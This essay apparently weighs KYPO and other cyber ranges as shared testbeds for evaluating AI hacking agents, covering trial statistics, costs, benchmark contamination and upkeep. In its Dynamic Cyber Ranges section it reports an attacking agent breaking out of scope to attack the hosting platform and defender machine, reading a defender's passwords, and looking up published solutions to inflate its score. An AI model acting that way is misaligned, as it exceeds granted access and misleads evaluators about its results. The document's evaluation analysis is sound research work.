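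Running 42 trials for each of two agents makes 84 trials, or 252 hours. That is ten and a half days if the trials run one at a time, or 63 hours if they run four at a time. If a build took an hour instead of half an hour, the total would rise by 42 hours to 294, so the assumed build time matters less than the agent's time limit. Telling a 30% success rate from a 40% one would take about 22 days, running four trials at a time. These figures exclude spare sandboxes for the scripted solution, failed builds and model usage fees. The fees could easily exceed the cost of the server.

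Bokri's server in Belgium held 30 small sandboxes, so it could in principle run the 84 trials in three batches over nine hours. But his test put little load on the server. Agents don't stop to read or take breaks, so 30 of them scanning networks or guessing passwords at once would compete for the same processors and disk.

### Why crowded trials are not independent

The formulas above assume that trials are independent, which is false on an overloaded cloud. Suppose a web server normally replies in one second but takes eight when the cloud is busy. The agent's scanning tool times out after five seconds and reports that there is no web server. The agent looks elsewhere and fails, as do the other agents running at the same time, so the evaluator records many failures that all have the same cause.

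The loss is easy to estimate. If an agent's trials run in batches of *b*, and the outcomes within a batch have a correlation *r* (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they are always the same), *n* trials contain about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*b* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.1, 42 trials in two batches of 21 are worth only 14. In batches of two, they are worth 38. The real correlation on a KYPO server is unknown, and an evaluator would have to estimate it from her own results.

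She can find a safe batch size by running the scripted solution in one sandbox on an otherwise idle server, then in two at once, then four, then eight. When the solution starts to fail or take noticeably longer, the server is too busy. An agent may load the server more heavily than the script does, so she should keep batches well below that size. On a shared cloud, she would also have to repeat the test at different times of day.

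The model provider's limit on requests per minute can cause the same problem. If 20 agents share one account's limit, they slow each other down even when the sandboxes have plenty of capacity.

Every batch should contain the same number of trials for each agent, in random order. A slowdown one afternoon then affects both agents instead of looking like a difference between them.

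## KYPO and its alternatives as a shared test range

A few dozen trials on KYPO can take days, because every sandbox contains real virtual machines. That is acceptable for comparing two finished agents but far too slow for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error and may need millions of attempts. If each attempt occupied a sandbox for three hours and a server ran 30 at a time, a million attempts would take more than 11 years.

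Čeleda, Vykopal and Švábenský, who had all published work on KYPO, joined the Brno team of a project that took a faster approach. The team wanted a testbed where AI attackers and defenders could compete with each other and with people. According to Masaryk University's *AI-Dojo*, the Interior Ministry funded the project, which the university ran with the Czech Technical University in Prague from January 2022 to March 2025.

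### The simulators from AI-Dojo

Stratosphere Laboratory in Prague planned to train agents in a simulation and then move them to real machines. Its *AI-Dojo Project* describes a simulated version that would run on a single computer and an emulated version that would use real hosts and containers. The agents would use the same commands in both.

The Brno team's simulator is called CYST. Drašar, Ruman and colleagues explain in *The Road Towards Autonomous Cybersecurity Agents* that everything in CYST happens through messages. To break into a web server, an agent first sends a scan message, which the simulated routers deliver if their rules allow it. The server's model replies with a list of services, and the agent sends a message with an exploit attached. CYST simulates the attack without running a real exploit, by checking whether the exploit fits the service and whether the agent has any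 password or token it needs. If both checks pass, the agent gets a session on the server.

Unlike most simulators of this kind, CYST doesn't give agents rewards or a summary of the network's state. Drašar and colleagues left these out because an agent that relied on them couldn't continue learning on a real network, where nobody supplies them. CYST can also convert its messages into network traffic records and pass them to a real intrusion detection system, so the developers don't have to write a simulated one.

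NetSecGame, from the Prague group at Stratosphere Laboratory, builds on CYST. Its documentation includes a sample task in which the attacker starts with one random computer in a small network and a server outside it. The attacker has 25 steps to copy a particular file from an internal server to the outside one. Each step deducts a point and success earns 100, so an agent that finishes in ten steps gets about 90. The evaluator can add a simple defender that acts on chance and fixed rules and does not learn.

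When Stratosphere Laboratory released version 0.1.0 of *NetSecGame* in January 2026, it promised millions of training steps in a fraction of the time a virtualised range would need. The announcement gives no measurements, but the claim is plausible because a step in a simulator only changes some values in memory. The simulator in *NASimEmu* (Janisch, Pevný and Lisý, 2023), built at the same university as *NetSecGame*, could run hundreds of simulated networks at once, and the experiments used 256.

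#### What the speed costs

In NASimEmu, an exploit always works if the right service is running on the target. On a real machine, it may fail because an administrator has patched the service or configured it unusually. NASimEmu also doesn't let an agent find a password on one machine and use it on another, which is one of the most common ways to move through a real network. Janisch and colleagues acknowledge both limits.

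CYST is more detailed and handles passwords. Drašar and colleagues compared it with three other simulators and rated it at least as realistic as any of them, though they were judging their own program. But they gave its model of attack routes the second-lowest of four grades for concreteness, and concluded that both CYST and its closest rival, CybORG, had to be extended considerably before anyone could use them to develop agents for real networks.

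The usual remedy is to train agents in a simulator and then test them on real machines, but researchers often don't reach the second step. Janisch and colleagues did so once, and their simulator-trained agent also worked on virtual machines. CybORG's developers told them that its emulated version had been discontinued and never published. CYST's test network can run in Docker containers, but Drašar and colleagues left this out of their comparison. Nyberg, Berglund and colleagues (2026), in *The MAL Simulator*, built a network on the Swedish range Crate and found that carrying out actions and collecting data there was too slow for training agents directly. They wrote a simulator instead and left testing the trained agents on Crate for later.

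#### No known link to KYPO

KYPO could have provided AI-Dojo's real machines, and people on the project could have arranged this. But none of the published descriptions of AI-Dojo, CYST or NetSecGame mentions KYPO, and the only emulation that Drašar and colleagues describe uses Docker. The most likely reason is that containers start faster and don't need OpenStack. But containers on a Linux server can't provide the Windows machines that most company networks have.

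CYST and NetSecGame could still be connected to KYPO. NASimEmu translates each of an agent's actions into a Metasploit command and converts the resulting log into the form the agent expects. A similar translator could sit between CYST and a KYPO sandbox. NetSecGame already has a mode that carries out actions on the real network of the computer it runs on. An evaluator could try installing it on a sandbox's starting machine, but running that mode on an office computer would direct the attacks at the office network.

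Simulator speed matters much less for language-model agents, because the model is already trained and evaluators need tens of trials rather than millions. Evaluators also want to see what the agent does with a real command line, including things nobody expected. The best-known network tests of these agents therefore use emulation.

### MHBench

The closest alternative to KYPO is MHBench, a set of test networks from Carnegie Mellon University (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, *Incalmo*, 2025). It uses Python and Ansible to build its networks on OpenStack, so an institution that can run KYPO already has most of what it needs to run MHBench.

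MHBench has 40 networks of 22 to 50 hosts. The researchers designed ten by hand, some from reports of real attacks, and wrote a program to generate the other 30. One of the ten is based on the 2017 breach of the credit bureau Equifax, and the agent has to do much the same as the attackers, who broke into two web servers through a known flaw, found passwords stored in plain text on one of them, and used those to copy data from 48 databases.

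Singer and colleagues ran two attackers, both using the language model Claude Sonnet 4, on all 40 networks, with five trials of up to 75 minutes each. In the first, the model typed its own commands, guided by instructions written with an expert's help. In the second, called Incalmo, the model only chose among five large tasks, such as scanning a network or moving to another machine, and ordinary programs carried them out. Incalmo succeeded on 37 networks and the first attacker on three.

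The software around a model can therefore matter more than the model, so an evaluator who reports only the model's name may leave out the most important part of the result. Incalmo did well even with small, cheap models, but when the researchers removed the five large tasks, it failed with all ten models on every network they tried.

"Succeeded" here means only that the attacker obtained at least one of the targets in at least one of five trials. An agent with a 20% chance per trial would pass this test 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.672). Singer and colleagues also report a stricter measure, success in all five trials, which Incalmo achieved on 28 networks.

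MHBench has no defenders, and nobody uses the networks while the agent attacks. One of the paper's authors works at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

### The Last Ones

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has a range called The Last Ones. It imitates a company network with about 20 hosts in four subnetworks. The attack starts inside the network and has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

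No model had completed it before April 2026, when AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had done so in 3 of 10 attempts. The model averaged 22 steps, and the next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026). The newer Mythos Preview also completed AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts.

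The step count is more informative than the success rate because it distinguishes an agent that fails at the start from one that fails at step 31. It also let AISI rank models that never finished. In July, AISI found that GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is less than seven months older.

These results depend on the budget, which was up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) per attempt. AISI thinks a larger budget would probably have raised the scores further, especially for recent models. It also describes its ranges as small and undefended, and plans to add active defences.

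SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI* quotes AISI thanking the company for designing and building AISI's ranges. SpecterOps also sells similar ranges as a managed service. An evaluator with money but no OpenStack administrator might sensibly choose that service over KYPO, but would then depend on the company for every rebuild.

### Dynamic Cyber Ranges

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) studied active defences by putting AI defenders into networks that an AI agent was attacking. All nine authors worked for either Alias Robotics, which develops AI for security, or CYBER RANGES, which sells exercises to governments and armed forces. Both companies would benefit if evaluators decided that ordinary ranges were obsolete.

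They first ran the attacker, Claude Opus 4.6, against eight MHBench networks without a defender. It had an hour on each network and captured 67 of 164 flags, pieces of text that prove an attacker reached a target, including every flag in four of the smaller networks. Unlike Incalmo, it chose its own commands, so the failures that Singer and colleagues saw with Sonnet 4 were already out of date.

They then repeated two of the networks with a defender present. A single defender on one important machine made little difference, because the attacker could usually go around it. Defenders on every machine, or one defender with administrator access to all of them, reduced the attacker to nothing:

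| Defence | Flags captured, 6 hosts | Flags captured, 30 hosts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One machine defended | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| Every machine defended separately | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| One defender controlling every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

The paper's introduction gives the undefended result as 100% on both networks, but on the larger one it was 67%. The zeros there came from defenders setting the firewalls to refuse all traffic, which made every server unreachable. This stopped the attacker but would also have kept out customers. At Cyber Czech, a team that did this would have lost most of its points for keeping services running. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues had no such penalty, so their defenders could win this way.

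The experiments on the company's own ranges are more realistic. In a copy of a technology firm's network with no defender, the attacker took over 11 of 13 hosts in just over four hours. With Opus 4.6 defending, the attacker took over six hosts in 12 hours, but still gained control of the central account system. The defender had changed the administrators' passwords but left the default password on the monitoring system, where the attacker found a record of the commands used to change the administrators' passwords.

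In the second network, which represented a healthcare provider and a government agency, the attacker took over nothing when facing a defender. This is limited evidence that the defender helped, because the researchers stopped the run after less than seven hours. Without a defender, the attacker had needed about 48 hours in several sessions to take over everything. The researchers also tried a much smaller model, alias2-mini, as the defender. It set up firewall rules on its own machine instead of the ones under attack and never detected the attacker. The attacker still made no progress in more than four and a half hours, mostly because the network had strong passwords and limits on login attempts.

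The abstract reports that defenders cut attackers' success to between 0 and 55%. That range excludes the single-machine defences, where the attacker still captured at least 60% of the flags, and the firm's network with alias2-mini defending, where the attacker again took 11 of 13 hosts. These results suggest that a capable defender can slow an attacker considerably, but how much is uncertain because most of the comparisons rest on one or two runs. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues call for statistical evaluation.

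The researchers openly report what went wrong, and some of the problems matter to anyone who runs KYPO. When the attacking agent couldn't reach its targets, it began attacking the underlying OpenStack platform, the management network and the defender's machine. In another run, the attacker and defender shared a computer, and the attacker read the defender's instructions, which contained the administrators' passwords. The researchers then gave them separate machines. To address the attacks on OpenStack, they told the attacking agent that the platform was off limits, but this instruction doesn't technically prevent it from attacking the platform again.

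### The ranges compared

This table compares KYPO with the alternatives as a basis for shared tests:

| Range | Licence | How to rebuild it | Size | Defenders | Public access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KYPO | MIT | Files in Git, built on OpenStack | The author decides | None included | Code and examples |
| MHBench | Released as open source | Python and Ansible on OpenStack | 22–50 hosts | None originally | Code and networks |
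| The Last Ones | No public licence known | AISI's posts don't explain | About 20 hosts | None yet | Results only |
| CYBER RANGES scenarios | Commercial | The company does it | About 15 and 20 hosts | AI defenders in some runs | Confidential |
| NetSecGame | Public source code | Restart the program with a YAML file | Small simulated networks | Optional | Code and examples |

KYPO can build many copies of any network, but like the CYBER RANGES scenarios, it wasn't made for testing agents, and it doesn't come with a suitable set of networks. MHBench has such a set, and moving one of its networks to KYPO would mean rewriting the layout as a topology definition, though much of the Ansible code could probably stay.

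### The case for sharing

The argument for several evaluators running their trials on one common range has three steps. The licence lets anyone run the range, evaluators who use the same definitions get comparable results, and those results are valuable enough to justify sharing the cost of upkeep. Each step could fail even if the previous one holds.

#### An open licence lets others run it

This is true as far as permission goes, because KYPO has the MIT licence.

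MHBench is the better evidence that people use such permission. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, who did not build it, ran it and added their own defenders. They couldn't do this on Hack The Box's commercial practice networks, which don't allow users to install defenders or look inside the machines. Technical faults there, such as dropped connections, also cut short 8 of one agent's 10 runs. After Hack The Box closed Battlegrounds, its live attack-and-defence arena, nobody could repeat the experiments that depended on it.

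KYPO's open licence lets people use the software, but they still need an OpenStack cloud and someone who understands it. The Swedish defence agency and Brno University of Technology both installed KYPO and then relied on ranges of their own. An open licence is better seen as protection against losing a range than as a reason to expect many users.

#### Shared definitions make results comparable

Shared test ranges help researchers compare results, but much less than one might hope. For example, two teams describe different versions of MHBench under the same name. Singer and colleagues used networks of 22 to 50 hosts and allowed 75 minutes, while Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues used networks of 2 to 30 hosts and allowed 60. The first team counted networks where the attacker got anything at all (37 of 40), and the second counted flags (67 of 164), so the scores don't show which attacker was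 better. The survey *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026) lists ten environments for MHBench, apparently from an earlier version.

A shared range would therefore also need a shared test procedure. Evaluators would have to fix the version of each network, the budget, the starting position and what counts as success, and publish the program around the model. *Introducing SOLVE+*, from the commercial evaluator Irregular, proposes a common way to score whole attack scenarios. The method is at version 0.5, so evaluators should treat it as a draft.

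Identical procedures on different servers could still give different results, because a slow cloud can make an agent's tools time out. Before pooling results, each laboratory should run the same scripted attack and the same reference agent. If the reference agent succeeds in 50% of trials in Brno and 20% in London, the ranges have a problem, and the laboratories shouldn't compare new agents until they fix it.

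#### Comparable results justify common upkeep

The saving is easy to state. Let *c* be the cost of building and maintaining a set of networks, *n* the number of evaluators, and *s* what each spends on installing and learning a shared version. Working separately costs *nc*, and sharing costs *c* + *ns*, so sharing is cheaper if

*s* < *c*(*n* − 1)/*n*.

With two evaluators, the shared version must cost each of them less than half as much as building their own, but with ten it can cost up to 90% as much. A laboratory that already has OpenStack would easily stay within that limit. One that has to buy servers and hire an administrator might not, and would do better to rent time on another range.

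*Hackers or Hallucinators?* says networks of several hosts are relatively expensive to build and maintain. Singer and colleagues estimated that running nine attack systems with ten models on all 40 networks could cost $270,000 in model fees and take 937 days if the trials ran one after another. A shared range wouldn't reduce the fees for testing a new agent, but evaluators could reuse each other's results for agents already tested instead of paying to repeat the trials.

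The stronger reason for sharing is that outsiders could check important results. When AISI reports that a model completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, other laboratories can't repeat the test on the same network. AISI has no obvious motive to misreport the result, but some companies that test their own models do. A developer's claim would be more credible if a rival or a regulator could rebuild the network and repeat the test.

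Whether that justifies shared maintenance depends on how many evaluators want the same tests. A bank that wants to know if an agent could break into a network like its own has little use for a shared test network. Government institutes and AI developers would benefit much more, because they mostly want to know whether one model is more dangerous than another.

### Objections

Published tests may end up in models' training data. Singer and colleagues expected this to happen to MHBench and proposed keeping some networks unpublished. The risk is greater for exercises that people have already discussed online. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) includes ten small ranges made from containers. Several come from VulnHub, a public collection of vulnerable machines for which hobbyists have posted solutions for years.

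An agent may also look up the answers during the test. On one of the Hack The Box networks, the attacker used by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues appeared to capture 19 of 27 flags, but the researchers discovered that it had found published solutions. They could confirm only 14 flags. Blocking internet access prevents this, but doesn't remove any solutions the model learned in training.

The best approach is to share the platform and keep the test networks private. KYPO suits this well because its code and its sandbox definitions are in separate repositories. But outsiders can't inspect a private network for mistakes or repeat the trials, which defeats much of the purpose of sharing. A compromise would be to publish a checksum of each network's files at the start and the files when the network is retired, so that readers could confirm nobody had changed the test. Generating new layouts automatically,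 as Singer and colleagues did for 30 of their networks, would also help, but KYPO has no generator for whole networks.

#### Fixed networks become too easy

Within about a month, The Last Ones went from unsolved to being solved in more than half of one model's attempts. A shared range could therefore become obsolete before its users agree on the rules.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues think AI defenders will keep the test hard, because they will improve along with the attackers. But if both improve at the same rate, the test can't show how much better the attackers have become. If attackers succeed half the time in both 2026 and 2028, both sides may have improved enormously or not at all.

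An evaluator who wants to track progress should therefore keep the defender the same from year to year. The defender could be a fixed program or a downloaded model, since a company may withdraw a model that it hosts. The evaluator should also subtract points when the defender makes a service unavailable, as Cyber Czech did. A defended network would still become too easy eventually, though later than an undefended one. Adding harder networks every year is less elegant but gives clearer results, as long as evaluators keep running the old networks for a while so that the scores overlap.

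#### Criminals could train agents on it

An open range also gives attackers a safe place to practise. Singer and colleagues accept that Incalmo has the same problem, but argue that such security tools have historically helped defenders more than attackers. They told the leading model developers about their results before others could build on them.

The most convincing reply for KYPO is that it would add very little to what is already public. MHBench, Incalmo, CYST and NetSecGame are available, as are Metasploit and many vulnerable practice machines, and KYPO itself has been available since 2020. Training on a range like this is also slow, as Nyberg and colleagues found with Crate, so someone who wanted millions of attempts would choose a simulator.

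This reply is less convincing for what evaluators might put on the platform. A realistic copy of a particular power company's network, or an attack program that works much better than the public ones, could help a criminal even if the platform doesn't. Improving an agent also doesn't always take millions of attempts. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite research in which attackers made an agent over 40% more capable within a fixed computing budget. Evaluators can share the platform freely and still decide separately whether to share each network and each agent.

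### Who would look after it

The objection that has most often proved right is that nobody maintains shared software once the money runs out. Active development of KYPO has ended. AI-Dojo's funding stopped in March 2025, although the Prague group released NetSecGame ten months later and promised more scenarios and public competitions. That is a good sign, but a laboratory's goodwill is not a dependable way to maintain tests that governments may rely on.

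A paid host could fix this. It would keep the disk images, number each version of a network, repair the installer when OpenStack changes, and retire networks that had become too easy. It could also run trials for evaluators who have no cloud of their own, which would help small laboratories more than any licence. Masaryk University is an obvious candidate because it knows the software. A company like SpecterOps could also do the work, but the contract should require it to deposit the files with someone else in case the service shuts down, as Battlegrounds did.

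European policy has treated cyber ranges as shared infrastructure for years, though mainly for teaching people. The EU's pilot projects tried two models: CONCORDIA shared exercises, while ECHO connected the ranges themselves. Masaryk University proposed a foundation for KYPO, but no one set it up. If it existed, it might now host tests of AI agents too.

The Czech Interior Ministry came closer to supporting a shared test range when it funded AI-Dojo. According to the Prague group, one of the project's main goals was to let the community deploy its own algorithms and measure their performance, which is effectively a proposal for such a range. But the ministry paid for a little more than three years of research, and a project grant isn't suited to maintaining a range for ten years.

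Britain's AISI, by contrast, keeps its ranges private. It uses them to inform the government about AI attackers and works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which turns such findings into advice for businesses. AISI has promised new ranges, improvements to the existing ones and active defences, so it already does much of what a host would do, but its May 2026 post doesn't propose letting others run the ranges. Secrecy makes sense because it keeps the tests out of training data. AISI could still publish its older networks once models solve them reliably, which may soon be true of The Last Ones.
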